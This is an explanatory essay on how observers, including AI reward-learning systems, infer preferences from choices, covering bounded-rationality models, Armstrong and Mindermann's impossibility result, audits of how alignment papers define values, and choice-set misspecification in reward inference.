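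With only three options, no choices can refute this theory. At most, they reveal that a person ranks her pick from the full menu above one or both of the others, which can't produce a contradiction. All 24 choice functions therefore fit the theory, while only six fit a fixed ranking. Four options are enough for a test. Under the theory, someone who picks $a$ from $\{a, b, c\}$ but $c$ from $\{a, c\}$ must rank $a$ above $b$. If she also picks $b$ from $\{a, b, d\}$ but $d$ from $\{b, d\}$, she must rank $b$ above $a$, so the theory is false.

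Shortlisting, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007, leads to a different conclusion about the student. In this theory, people use one criterion to eliminate some options and a second to choose among the rest. The target and the competitor can't eliminate each other, because she picks each of them when the other is available. When they are the only options, both survive and she picks the competitor, so she must prefer it by her second criterion. When the decoy is present, she picks the target, so the decoy must have eliminated the competitor. Huber and colleagues had similarly suggested that students might compare the decoy with the competitor first and drop the competitor.

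An experimenter can test this by offering the student only the decoy and the competitor. According to shortlisting, she should pick the decoy. If she picks the competitor, shortlisting is false, but her choice is still consistent with limited attention.

Suppose a shopper picks $b$ from $\{a, b\}$ but $a$ from $\{a, b, d, e\}$. If she always picks the best available option, no fixed ranking fits both choices. The table shows the different conclusions about her preferences that would follow under four other theories that de Clippel and Rozen analyse.

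| Theory | What the two choices reveal |
|---|---|
| Choice overload: anything she notices on a long menu, she also notices on a shorter one | She prefers $b$ to $a$ |
| Limited attention | She prefers $a$ to at least one of $d$ and $e$ |
| Shortlisting | She prefers $b$ to $a$ by her second criterion, and $d$ or $e$ eliminates $b$ by her first |
| Reference dependence: the most salient option determines which of several rankings she uses | At least one of $d$ and $e$ is more salient than $a$ |

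Under limited attention, we can infer only that she ranks $a$ above $d$ or above $e$, because the two menus differ by both options. She must have noticed at least one of them, but we can't tell which. Offering her $\{a, b, d\}$ would help. If she picks $a$, she ranks $a$ above $d$, because removing $d$ changes her choice to $b$. If she picks $b$ or $d$, she ranks $a$ above $e$, because removing $e$ from the longest menu changes her choice.

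Even if she has a stable ranking, what an observer can infer about it therefore depends on how the observer models her choices. An observer who assumes choice overload will conclude that she prefers $b$ to $a$, while one who assumes limited attention can't tell which she prefers.

### Records with missing menus

A theory can seem to fit every choice in a record and still have no way to account for the next one. De Clippel and Rozen show this for limited attention with six choices:

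| Menu | $\{a,e\}$ | $\{e,f\}$ | $\{a,b,d\}$ | $\{a,d,e\}$ | $\{b,d,e\}$ | $\{b,e,f\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | $e$ | $f$ | $d$ | $a$ | $b$ | $e$ |

The theory can't explain the shopper's choices. It has to allow some choice from $\{b, d\}$, a menu that isn't in the record, but given her recorded choices it rules out both $b$ and $d$. Earlier researchers checked the theory's conditions only on the menus in the record, so they would have accepted the ranking $a, d, e, b, f$, which seems to work if on each menu the shopper notices only her pick and the options she ranks below it.

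1. She picks $a$ from $\{a, d, e\}$ but $e$ from $\{a, e\}$, so she ranks $a$ above $d$. She picks $e$ from $\{b, e, f\}$ but $f$ from $\{e, f\}$, so she ranks $e$ above $b$.
2. She picks $d$ from $\{a, b, d\}$ even though she ranks $a$ higher, so she hasn't noticed $a$. Removing $a$ therefore changes nothing, and she must pick $d$ from $\{b, d\}$.
3. She picks $b$ from $\{b, d, e\}$ even though she ranks $e$ higher, so she hasn't noticed $e$. Removing $e$ changes nothing either, and she must pick $b$ from $\{b, d\}$.

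This problem arises for shortlisting, but not for someone who always picks the best available option, because an observer who finds a ranking that fits the record can apply it to any new menu. De Clippel and Rozen (2012), in *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets*, describe someone who picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$. Her choices from three larger menus show that none of these options can eliminate another, so all three survive when she faces $\{a, b, c\}$. Her second criterion then ranks them in a cycle, so the theory doesn't determine what she picks.

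Checking a record properly can also be very slow. Suppose two menus partly overlap, and the shopper picks different options from them although both picks were on both menus. Limited attention then implies that she ranks at least one of her picks above an option found only on the menu she picked it from. For $\{a, b, d\}$ and $\{b, d, e\}$, she must rank $d$ above $a$ or $b$ above $e$. In the record above, both are impossible. In general, the observer has to choose one side of every such statement so that the chosen rankings never form a circle. With 20 statements, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or more than a million.

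De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing for limited attention and testing for shortlisting are both NP-hard. A method that did either quickly for every record of choices could also quickly solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Not every "or" causes this difficulty. Theories of choice overload and reference dependence reduce to statements that at least one of a set of options ranks above a particular option, such as "$b$ or $d$ ranks above $a$". The observer can then build a ranking from the top. She starts with any option that no statement requires to rank below another, crosses out the statements it satisfies, and repeats this with the remaining options. If she gets stuck before ranking every option, the theory is false.

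The harder theories also become easy to test when the record includes the right extra menus. For limited attention, whenever the choices from two menus conflict, the record needs a third menu made up of the options those two share. In the example, this is the missing menu $\{b, d\}$. For shortlisting, the record needs every pair and every menu of three whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

### Recent models and the assumptions behind them

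Several recent models promise a unique ranking from fairly modest data. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, need only the choice probabilities from all menus of two and three options. In their model, a person deliberates with probability $\alpha$ and then picks the best option. Otherwise she chooses intuitively, following Luce's axiom with a weight $w$ for each option:

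$$P(x \mid M) = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is best in } M] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y \in M} w(y)}$$

The term in bold is 1 if $x$ is the best option and 0 otherwise. In an example from the paper, the person ranks four options $x, y, z, t$, deliberates a fifth of the time, and has weights of 0.1 for $x$ and 0.3 for each of the others. Her choices from the first three options are:

| Menu | Chooses $x$ (per cent) | Chooses $y$ (per cent) | Chooses $z$ (per cent) |
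|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x, y\}$ | 40 | 60 | – |
| $\{x, z\}$ | 40 | – | 60 |
| $\{y, z\}$ | – | 60 | 40 |
| $\{x, y, z\}$ | 31.4 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

She picks $x$ least often from every menu that contains it, yet changes in the odds show that it is her best option. Adding $z$ to $\{x, y\}$ raises the odds of $x$ against $y$ from 0.67 to 0.92, because $x$ keeps the 20 per cent it gets from deliberation while $z$ takes a share of the intuitive choices. Adding $x$ to $\{y, z\}$ lowers the odds of $y$ against $z$ from 1.5 to 1, because $y$ loses the 20 per cent it got as the better of the two. So $x$ ranks first and $y$ second. The model also predicts that $x$ will be the most popular option when all four are available, with 28 per cent against 24 per cent for each of the others.

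This works only if she deliberates equally often on every menu, makes no mistakes when she does, and otherwise follows Luce's axiom exactly. Even then, the ranking may not be hers, because the same formula describes someone who follows an outside recommendation with probability $\alpha$, as Masatlioglu and Vu note. It would also describe a crowd in which a fifth of people rank the options $x, y, z, t$ and the rest choose by softmax, so that $x$ is the favourite of only a minority. The basic model also satisfies regularity, so it can't explain the attraction effect without an extension in which product availability varies at random.

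*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) presents a model that can explain the decoy effect. In the model, people attend to each attribute, such as a phone's screen or camera, with some probability. One version gives each option credit for its rank on each attribute and averages this credit over the attributes. In an example with three phones, the best phone on an attribute gets half of the attention paid to that attribute, the next gets a third and the worst gets a sixth. A decoy helps its target because it ranks below the target on both attributes but below the competitor on only one.

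The same rule can't produce the compromise effect. A phone that ranks second on both attributes gets exactly the average of the two extremes' shares, so it can't be more popular than both. To identify this model, the observer needs choices from pairs with only one attribute shown, which give the ranking on that attribute. She also needs to know how often people take a single phone rather than nothing, which gives the attention they pay to the attribute. An online shop where customers filter products by one attribute might have such data. But the model assumes that attention to one attribute is independent of attention to another, which Basu Mallik and colleagues admit is doubtful for a cereal's fruit and its nutritional value.

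*Associative Networks in Decision Making* infers preferences using options that people can see but can't have. In its model, noticing one option can bring another to mind, which can produce the attraction effect. What people notice depends on which options they can see, including unavailable ones. Suppose a canteen leaves the curry on display but marks it as sold out. Diners still notice the same dishes, so only the curry's availability has changed. If soup's share rises, they must prefer curry to soup, because otherwise anyone who noticed both would already have chosen soup. This is an elegant way to hold attention fixed, but it fails if knowing that a dish has sold out changes how people look at it.

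### Are there preferences to recover?

All these models assume that the person had a ranking before she chose. Other psychologists, notably Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, have argued that people often construct their preferences as they choose. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people look for reasons, and sometimes make them up, to resolve the conflict between options and justify their choice to themselves and others. If so, the student may never have decided how much a point of quality is worth. The decoy gives her a reason to pick the cheap beer, and removing it doesn't reveal a preference she already had.

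Simonson found that both context effects were stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. The reasons account predicts this, since anyone can see that the target is better than the decoy, whatever their tastes. But people who expect an audience also have a new aim, making a choice that others will approve of, and they could pursue it while their own ranking stayed the same. Simonson also found that people who chose the target or the compromise tended to go through more elaborate and difficult decisions. We would expect the opposite if they had been taking a shortcut and making only the easiest comparison.

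The behavioural view has better evidence from choices with a right answer. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* cites a 2021 experiment in which the products had objective payoffs. Seeing unavailable options led people to make worse decisions, and they were willing to pay to avoid seeing them. One option was best before anyone chose, so people were failing to find it. The experiment doesn't show that each student also has a best beer before she chooses.

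An experiment could help decide between the two views. Researchers would randomly give half the students a decoy for the cheap beer and the other half a decoy for the expensive one. They would then remove the decoys, make sure that everyone had looked at all the options, and offer several new menus. If stable rankings lie behind the choices, the two groups should start to choose alike, and rankings estimated from some of the menus should predict choices on the others. If students construct their preferences, the groups may stay different because each student sticks to the view she formed the first time, or their choices may keep following whatever reasons each new menu offers. When Huber and colleagues repeated their session two weeks later, students made the same choice about 80 per cent of the time. That result fits both views, because the students may already have had firm preferences,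 or they may have formed them in the first session and remembered them.

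## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Every theory in the previous section states how a person's ranking turns into choices, which lets an observer infer the ranking from the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that without such a theory, choices would not rule out any reward function, even if the observer knew what the agent would do in every possible situation.

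An agent can be modelled as a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees only the policy, so any pair of planner and reward function that produces it is a possible explanation.

### Three explanations of the same choices

Suppose an agent picks $a$ from every menu that contains it, and $b$ from $\{b, c\}$. At least three explanations fit:

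| Planner | Reward for $a$ | Reward for $b$ | Reward for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Picks $a$ if possible and otherwise $b$, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent is a maximiser that values $a$ most. The second is a minimiser that values $c$ most and always chooses the option it likes least. The third has no values and acts from habit.

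These choices already cover every menu of two or more options. If a fourth option is added, the observer can extend all three explanations to match the agent's new choices. In general, any policy can be explained with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever reward function it receives.

This is why new environments don't help. Amin and Singh could use them to narrow down the reward function because they assumed that their agent chose optimally. When the planner is unknown, a new observation can rule out a policy along with every explanation of it, but it can't rule out any explanation of the agent's true policy. A test on a held-out menu fails for the same reason, and so does an interview, because what an agent says is part of its behaviour. A minimiser can misstate its preferences as well as choose against them, and tell us that it likes $a$ best.

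The problem matters if you want to help the agent, but not if you only want to predict its choices. A helper who can give the agent either $a$ or $b$ should give $a$ to the maximiser and $b$ to the minimiser. If the better option is worth 1 to the agent and the other 0, either gift might result in a loss of 1. Tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.5 in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind from 2017, showing that whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

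### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended explanation

The minimiser seems absurd, so we might tell the observer to choose the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something in a given programming language. Their argument starts from the intended explanation, which is the planner and reward function that match our judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong.

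1. Take the shortest program for the intended planner and reward function.
2. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. The program now produces the person's policy.
3. Add an instruction that turns this policy into a planner that ignores its reward function, and set the reward to zero everywhere.

The result is the fixed-habit explanation, which is only a few instructions longer than the intended one. A similar construction produces a maximiser whose reward is 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The observer can also reverse the sign of the intended reward function and have the planner reverse it back. This adds very little to the program but implies that the person wants the opposite of what we thought.

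The argument needs a language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if the operations never add more than $c$ to the length of an explanation. They prove that, in such a language, the fixed habit and the other trivial explanations are at most $c$ longer than the shortest explanation, and that reversing the signs changes an explanation's length by at most $c$. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation has the code "0" and every other explanation is very long. Most people would call that cheating, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

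Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove that the intended explanation is longer than the trivial ones. Their main reason is that human biases are so intricate. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to give the size of this effect for every person and product.

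If the conjecture is true, an observer who prefers simple explanations will choose a wrong one. If it is false, the intended explanation is among the shortest, but so are the trivial ones. The weaker conclusion, that simplicity alone doesn't identify the intended explanation, therefore holds whether or not the conjecture is true.

Two explanations that are both within $c$ bits of the shortest can still differ greatly in probability. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so with $c = 10$ an explanation could be up to 1,024 times as probable as its reversed twin. But the language determines which of the two is more probable, and more data can't change the ratio because both predict exactly the same behaviour.

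Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the fixed habit stays close to the simplest explanation even if the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the trivial explanations but would allow mixtures, such as an agent that acts from habit in half of situations and maximises a made-up reward in the rest.

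### Deciding what counts as a mistake

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In it, we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable representation of roughly what she wants. The problem is easy only in that the table already contains all her behaviour, and Christiano considers it wide open.

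Christiano points out that making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, leads only to perfect imitation. Suppose a woman orders salad at 60 per cent of her lunches and cake at the other 40. A model that imitates her perfectly also orders salad 60 per cent of the time. To choose better than she does, a machine has to know whether the cakes are lapses from her diet or the salads are concessions to her health-conscious colleagues. It can't learn this by predicting her orders more accurately, so its conclusion about what she values depends mostly on its model of her mistakes.

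Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts that these models would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

Observers who do assume a model of mistakes may pick the wrong one, as Steinhardt and Evans show. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will conclude that she wanted a walk. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and does it on the last day. One of the two models they compare assumes that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. An optimal agent would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting this model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. Once she writes it, the whole sequence counts as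 noise under this model, and the estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started.

The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose doing the work is worth −1 to Alice, the paper is worth 5 to her three days after she finishes it, and she divides each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Working today is then worth 5/4 − 1 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth 5/5 − 1/2 = 0.5. She makes the same calculation every day, so she puts off the work until the last day, when the only alternative is to get nothing. Someone using this model to interpret her delay never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

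In Alice's case, the observer considered the right bias, and it fitted the data best. This may not happen when people follow long plans. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of days. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but a few small errors elsewhere would make it less accurate overall.

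### What people assume about one another

People regularly work out what others want, although they too see only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions specify which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong uses a different Alice to show how such assumptions work. This Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to him and expect to flatter him by losing. We would normally find out by watching how she plays after glimpsing his cards, or by listening to what she tells her friends. But there could be an Alice who loves Bob and yet always acts exactly like someone who wants his money. We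 rule out this possibility because people aren't like that, though nothing in her behaviour would rule it out.

Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes that researchers extract the assumptions people already make about each other and build them into the learning program.

People only partly agree on how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A learning program would have to favour some of these judgements over others.

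Readers of Armstrong's post raised a second difficulty: a person's way of interpreting others is as hard to identify from behaviour as her preferences are. Armstrong agrees that it is no easier, but thinks researchers can identify both if they look at more than behaviour.

### Assuming a little competence

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that weak assumptions will be enough for observers. Suppose an agent picks $a$ over $b$, $a$ over $c$ and $b$ over $c$, and we assume only that it picks the better option from more than half of these pairs. Of the six strict orderings, only $abc$, $acb$ and $bac$ agree with at least two of the choices. All three rank $a$ above $c$, so we can infer that $a$ is better than $c$ for this agent. The assumption also excludes the minimiser and the agent that acts from habit and has no better or worse options.

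This is a useful result from a modest assumption, but the choices can't confirm that assumption. The assumption also allows mistakes to be concentrated in one area. Someone who chooses sensibly among hundreds of groceries but badly whenever he gambles would still be right about most pairs of options. An observer who trusted his gambling choices would be wrong about the decisions where he most needs help.

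### Looking inside the agent

The impossibility result covers only behaviour, so it doesn't apply to evidence about how an agent produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs that could be playing Alice's hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's confident manner and matches the bet if the chance is below a half. Both make the same move in this hand, but anyone who reads the code would say that the first wants to win and the second wants to lose.

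This also answers part of the argument about simplicity. The short program for the fixed habit contains the intended reward function, and someone who could read the program might find it there.

Reading the code works only if its labels mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and brains have no labelled variables. Armstrong suggests looking for people's mental models of a situation and for the parts of those models they judge better or worse. One reader objected that neuroscientists can't yet do this, and that someone who imagines another person's point of view has that person's judgements in her head as well as her own. Researchers would still have to assume which judgements are hers. Evidence about mechanisms can therefore rule out explanations that behaviour can't, but researchers still need assumptions to interpret it.

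### Whether preferences are values

Even if an observer inferred a person's preferences correctly, some philosophers would deny that the observer had found her values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a utility function leaves out the reasons behind a person's preferences. Many of these reasons use thick concepts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains that a thin concept such as "bad" evaluates something but says little else about it, while a thick concept such as "cruel" also describes it. Two people may both reject a chatbot's answer, one because it is cruel and the other because it is dishonest. Their choices show the same preference, although they would disagree about an answer that was kind but false.

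*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that some values may be incommensurable, with no common scale on which to weigh them. Suppose a woman can't decide whether to move abroad for work or stay near her parents. If she were indifferent, an extra £10 a year would decide it, but it doesn't. She eventually has to choose, and an observer who fits a utility function will record that she ranked one option above the other. The paper proposes that developers stop treating preferences as the target and instead have an AI assistant follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate.

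In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends his view that a preference is a person's judgement of how options compare, given everything she cares about. Choices also depend on beliefs, so they can't define preferences. The woman who walked to the closed café chose a pointless walk even though she preferred coffee. In *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism* (2012), Hausman also denies that preferences can be defined by expected advantage. A parent may prefer to give a kidney to a child while expecting to be worse off. So even a correct list of someone's preferences needn't show what is good for her.

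Hausman calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the usual objections show only that economists must refer to mental states when they describe the options. Economists can still treat preference itself as a matter of behaviour. In the café example, they could describe the option as walking to a café that she believes is open. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, argues that this and other recent defences fail. *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) holds that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference.

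Thoma's reading would remove much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If preferring $a$ to $b$ is just a way of behaving, the maximiser and the minimiser have the same preferences, and the observer has nothing more to discover about them. This reading is enough to predict how shoppers respond to prices. But an observer who reads preferences this way can't use them to identify cases where an agent chose something other than what it wanted, and a machine meant to correct people's mistakes has to identify those cases.

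### How alignment papers define values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Andrew Smart, Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examines what AI researchers mean by the values they want to teach machines. The team found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential papers, and kept the 94 that dealt with values in more than a cursory way. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it. The table gives their main findings, how often the two readers agreed, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

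| Finding | Share of papers (per cent) | Agreement (per cent) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79 | 75.1 | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90 | 88.8 | 0.54 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82 | 85.5 | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87 | 84.2 | 0.37 |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53 | 51.0 | 0.13 |

The paper's text gives average agreement as around 85 per cent, but the 15 questions in its table average about 70 per cent. The best-known result, that 79 per cent of papers don't define values, is one of the less certain. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most papers get the same answer, but a version that corrects for this is still only 0.50. The readers agreed more often about preferences and measurability.

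The team's selection method probably raised the share of papers that rely on preferences. Three of the four starting papers are about training machines on human preferences or feedback, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. The figures therefore describe this line of research better than they describe the whole field.

The audit also found that 91 per cent of the papers didn't specify whose values they meant. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful in one of the starting papers. They wrote that their method fitted the language model GPT-3 to what one particular group said it preferred, chiefly the raters and the researchers themselves, and they did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

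A paper that presents a faster way to fit a reward model doesn't necessarily need a theory of value. But if it claims, without one, that the model has learned human values, readers can't tell whether this means anything more than that the model predicts which answers the raters would pick.

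## What happens when the learner misjudges the options or the attention paid to them

An observer who correctly understands how someone chooses can still misread her choices by misjudging what she was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

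Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper cares about value for money, which makes the cheap pack worth 2 more to her, or about packaging, which makes the flashy pack worth 2 more. With softmax choice and $\beta = 1$, a shopper who saw both packs would buy the flashy one 11.9 per cent of the time in the first case and 88.1 per cent in the second. If the robot assumes she saw both, it is 88.1 per cent sure that she cares about packaging after she buys the flashy pack once, and more than 99.99 per cent sure after she buys it five times. But if she only ever notices the flashy pack, she buys it every time in both cases, so her purchases are no evidence either way, even though each one makes the robot more confident.

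### Assuming a menu for every kind of feedback

The robot in this example uses what Jeon and colleagues call reward-rational choice, which treats every kind of human feedback as a choice from a menu. A programmer has to specify the menu and a "grounding", a rule for which robot behaviour each option stands for. Switching the robot off, for instance, stands for moving as it has so far and then standing still. The robot then updates its beliefs about the reward function $r$ by Bayes's rule:

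$$P(r \mid c, M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in M} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c')))}\; P(r)$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $M$ is the assumed menu, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour that $c$ stands for, and $P(r)$ is the robot's prior probability for $r$. The table shows some of the menus that Jeon and colleagues propose.

| What the person does | Menu the robot assumes |
|---|---|
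| Picks the better of two robot movements | Those two movements |
| Demonstrates a task | Every movement she could have demonstrated |
| Pushes the robot's arm to correct it | Every push she could have given |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction that fits the task |
| Leaves a room in a certain state | Every state she could have left it in |

The person sees a list of options only in the first row. In the other rows, the robot learns from her choice among options that nobody listed. For example, if she says "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey by never moving. But she could have told it to stay still and didn't, so it infers that she wants it to go somewhere.

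A robot that finds a spotless carpet beside a paved path may infer that people avoid walking on the carpet, but perhaps someone laid it that morning and nobody has had the chance to walk on it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may assume the wrong set of options and so learn the wrong reward. They also suggest that robots could learn from which kind of feedback a person chose, since someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct it. But the robot could also be wrong about which kinds of feedback she was choosing between, because she may not know that it accepts corrections.

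### When the robot's menu differs from the person's

If a person chooses an option that isn't on the menu the robot assumed, the robot can detect that its assumption is wrong. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where the robot can't detect the error this way, because the choice is on both the assumed menu and the person's actual one. They divide these cases into five classes, according to how the menus overlap and whether the person could have chosen the best option across the two.

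The researchers tested each class in simulations where a person showed a robot how to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares and a goal in the far corner. The robot had to infer how much she liked or disliked lava and each step of the journey. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of menus in each of four grids, making 24 cases. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by learning from the menu it assumed she had instead of her actual one. Regret is negative when the wrong menu happens to lead to better behaviour.

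| Robot's menu compared with the person's | Can the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Larger | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Larger | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

Median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong menu often made no difference to how well the robot did. The mean of 2.06 in the last row comes from a few cases with very large regret, the worst of which, at 24.7, accounts for half of that mean. Twenty-four cases are too few to estimate the average well, but they show how much damage this kind of error can do. The largest regret was only 1.64 when the robot's menu was larger and the person couldn't choose the best option, and 1.17 when the menus partly overlapped and the person could choose the best option.

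In the worst cases, the robot concludes the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person dislikes both lava and long journeys, but has only two routes to choose from. Both take 30 steps, and one has 10 squares of lava while the other has 12. She takes the one with 10. The robot doesn't know about the 12-square route and thinks she could have taken a route with 20 steps and 4 squares of lava, or one with 25 steps and no lava. Of the three routes the robot considers, hers is the longest and has the most lava, so the robot's best explanation is that she likes both lava and long journeys.

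If the robot's menu had also included the route with 12 squares of lava, the robot would have known that she passed it over and concluded that she dislikes lava but likes long journeys, which is half right. A larger menu that includes all her options does less harm here than one that only partly overlaps hers because, if she picks the best of at least two options, the larger menu always contains something worse than her choice.

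Freedman and colleagues also prove that the wrong menu does no harm on average under two conditions. The person must pick the same option from either menu, and each pair of menus must be as likely as the same pair with the robot's and the person's menus swapped. Swapping the menus then turns every loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero, which is why the first two rows of the table cancel exactly.

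We shouldn't expect the second condition to hold outside simulations. People often overlook options that a robot can list, and the reverse is probably less common. The researchers acknowledge that random menus are unrealistic, and they tested one with a more plausible bias. In a fifth grid, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because "goal" suggests an end point. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This extra route led to a regret of 0.67, nearly three times the average for random menus with the same kind of error.

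They suggest that robots should lean towards assuming large menus, since this makes the worst class less likely. That seems sensible if the alternative is to leave out options the person had. But a large menu can also mislead a robot, as with the peanuts and the fifth grid, where both mistakes came from options the person hadn't considered.

### Near-duplicates on the menu

Even with a complete list of the options, a robot can infer the wrong values if it counts similar options separately, as softmax does with the red and blue buses. This problem comes up constantly in robotics because almost every movement has countless slight variations.

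Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's exponential by a measure of how many similar options there are:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the reward of movement $\xi$, and $s(\xi, \xi')$ measures how similar movements $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are. Three nearly identical routes then count as roughly one option.

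They tested the correction on 77 people recruited online. One group saw one good route on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same left route and three similar ones on the right. Softmax predicted that 23 per cent of them would go left, and the correction predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the corrected one. With so few people, though, the true share could be from about 25 to 57 per cent.

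Near-duplicates also affect how much a robot learns from a demonstration. When a demonstrated movement has many near-duplicates, they score well under the right reward function too and share the probability with it. The robot therefore infers too little from that demonstration, and too much from one with few near-duplicates.

The assumed menu for a real robot arm also depends on chance, because a computer can't list every movement and has to sample them. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeated the inference with different samples. When people had to keep the mug away from a laptop, the correction made conclusions from a single demonstration more consistent if the sample had 100 movements or fewer. With larger samples it made no difference, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations it made the conclusions less consistent. Nobody knew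 the 12 people's true reward functions, so this part of the study can't show which method was more accurate.

### Raters who miss the difference

Developers of language models usually show a rater exactly two answers, which seems to avoid the problem of not knowing what the options were. But the rater may read both and still miss the difference that matters, such as a false claim in a fluent paragraph. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this using rational inattention, an economic theory in which people decide how carefully to check something by weighing the benefit against the effort.

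Let $u(a, \omega)$ be the rater's payoff from choosing answer $a$ when the facts are $\omega$. She pays a cost $\kappa$ for each unit of information that her choice carries about the facts. Let $\pi(a \mid \omega)$ be the probability that she chooses $a$ given the facts, and $\bar\pi(a)$ the average of this probability over everything the facts might be. At the best trade-off, if she sometimes chooses each answer,

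$$u(a, \omega) - \kappa \log \frac{\pi(a \mid \omega)}{\bar\pi(a)}$$

is the same for both answers. Otherwise she could do better by shifting a little probability from one to the other. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(1 \mid \omega)}{\pi(0 \mid \omega)} = \log \frac{\bar\pi(1)}{\bar\pi(0)} + \frac{u(1, \omega) - u(0, \omega)}{\kappa}$$

The first term on the right is how much she leans towards answer 1 whatever the facts are. The second is the true difference in value, scaled down when checking is hard. Xing simplifies this to $\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$, where $\ell$ is the log odds of choosing answer 1, $\eta$ covers leanings such as a preference for whatever comes first, $\Delta$ is the difference in value she would find after careful thought, and $\beta$ measures attention. It works like the $\beta$ in softmax but can differ from one pair of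 answers to the next. The theory motivates this simplified formula, but it is still an assumption, because the derivation covers only choices made under a given set of facts.

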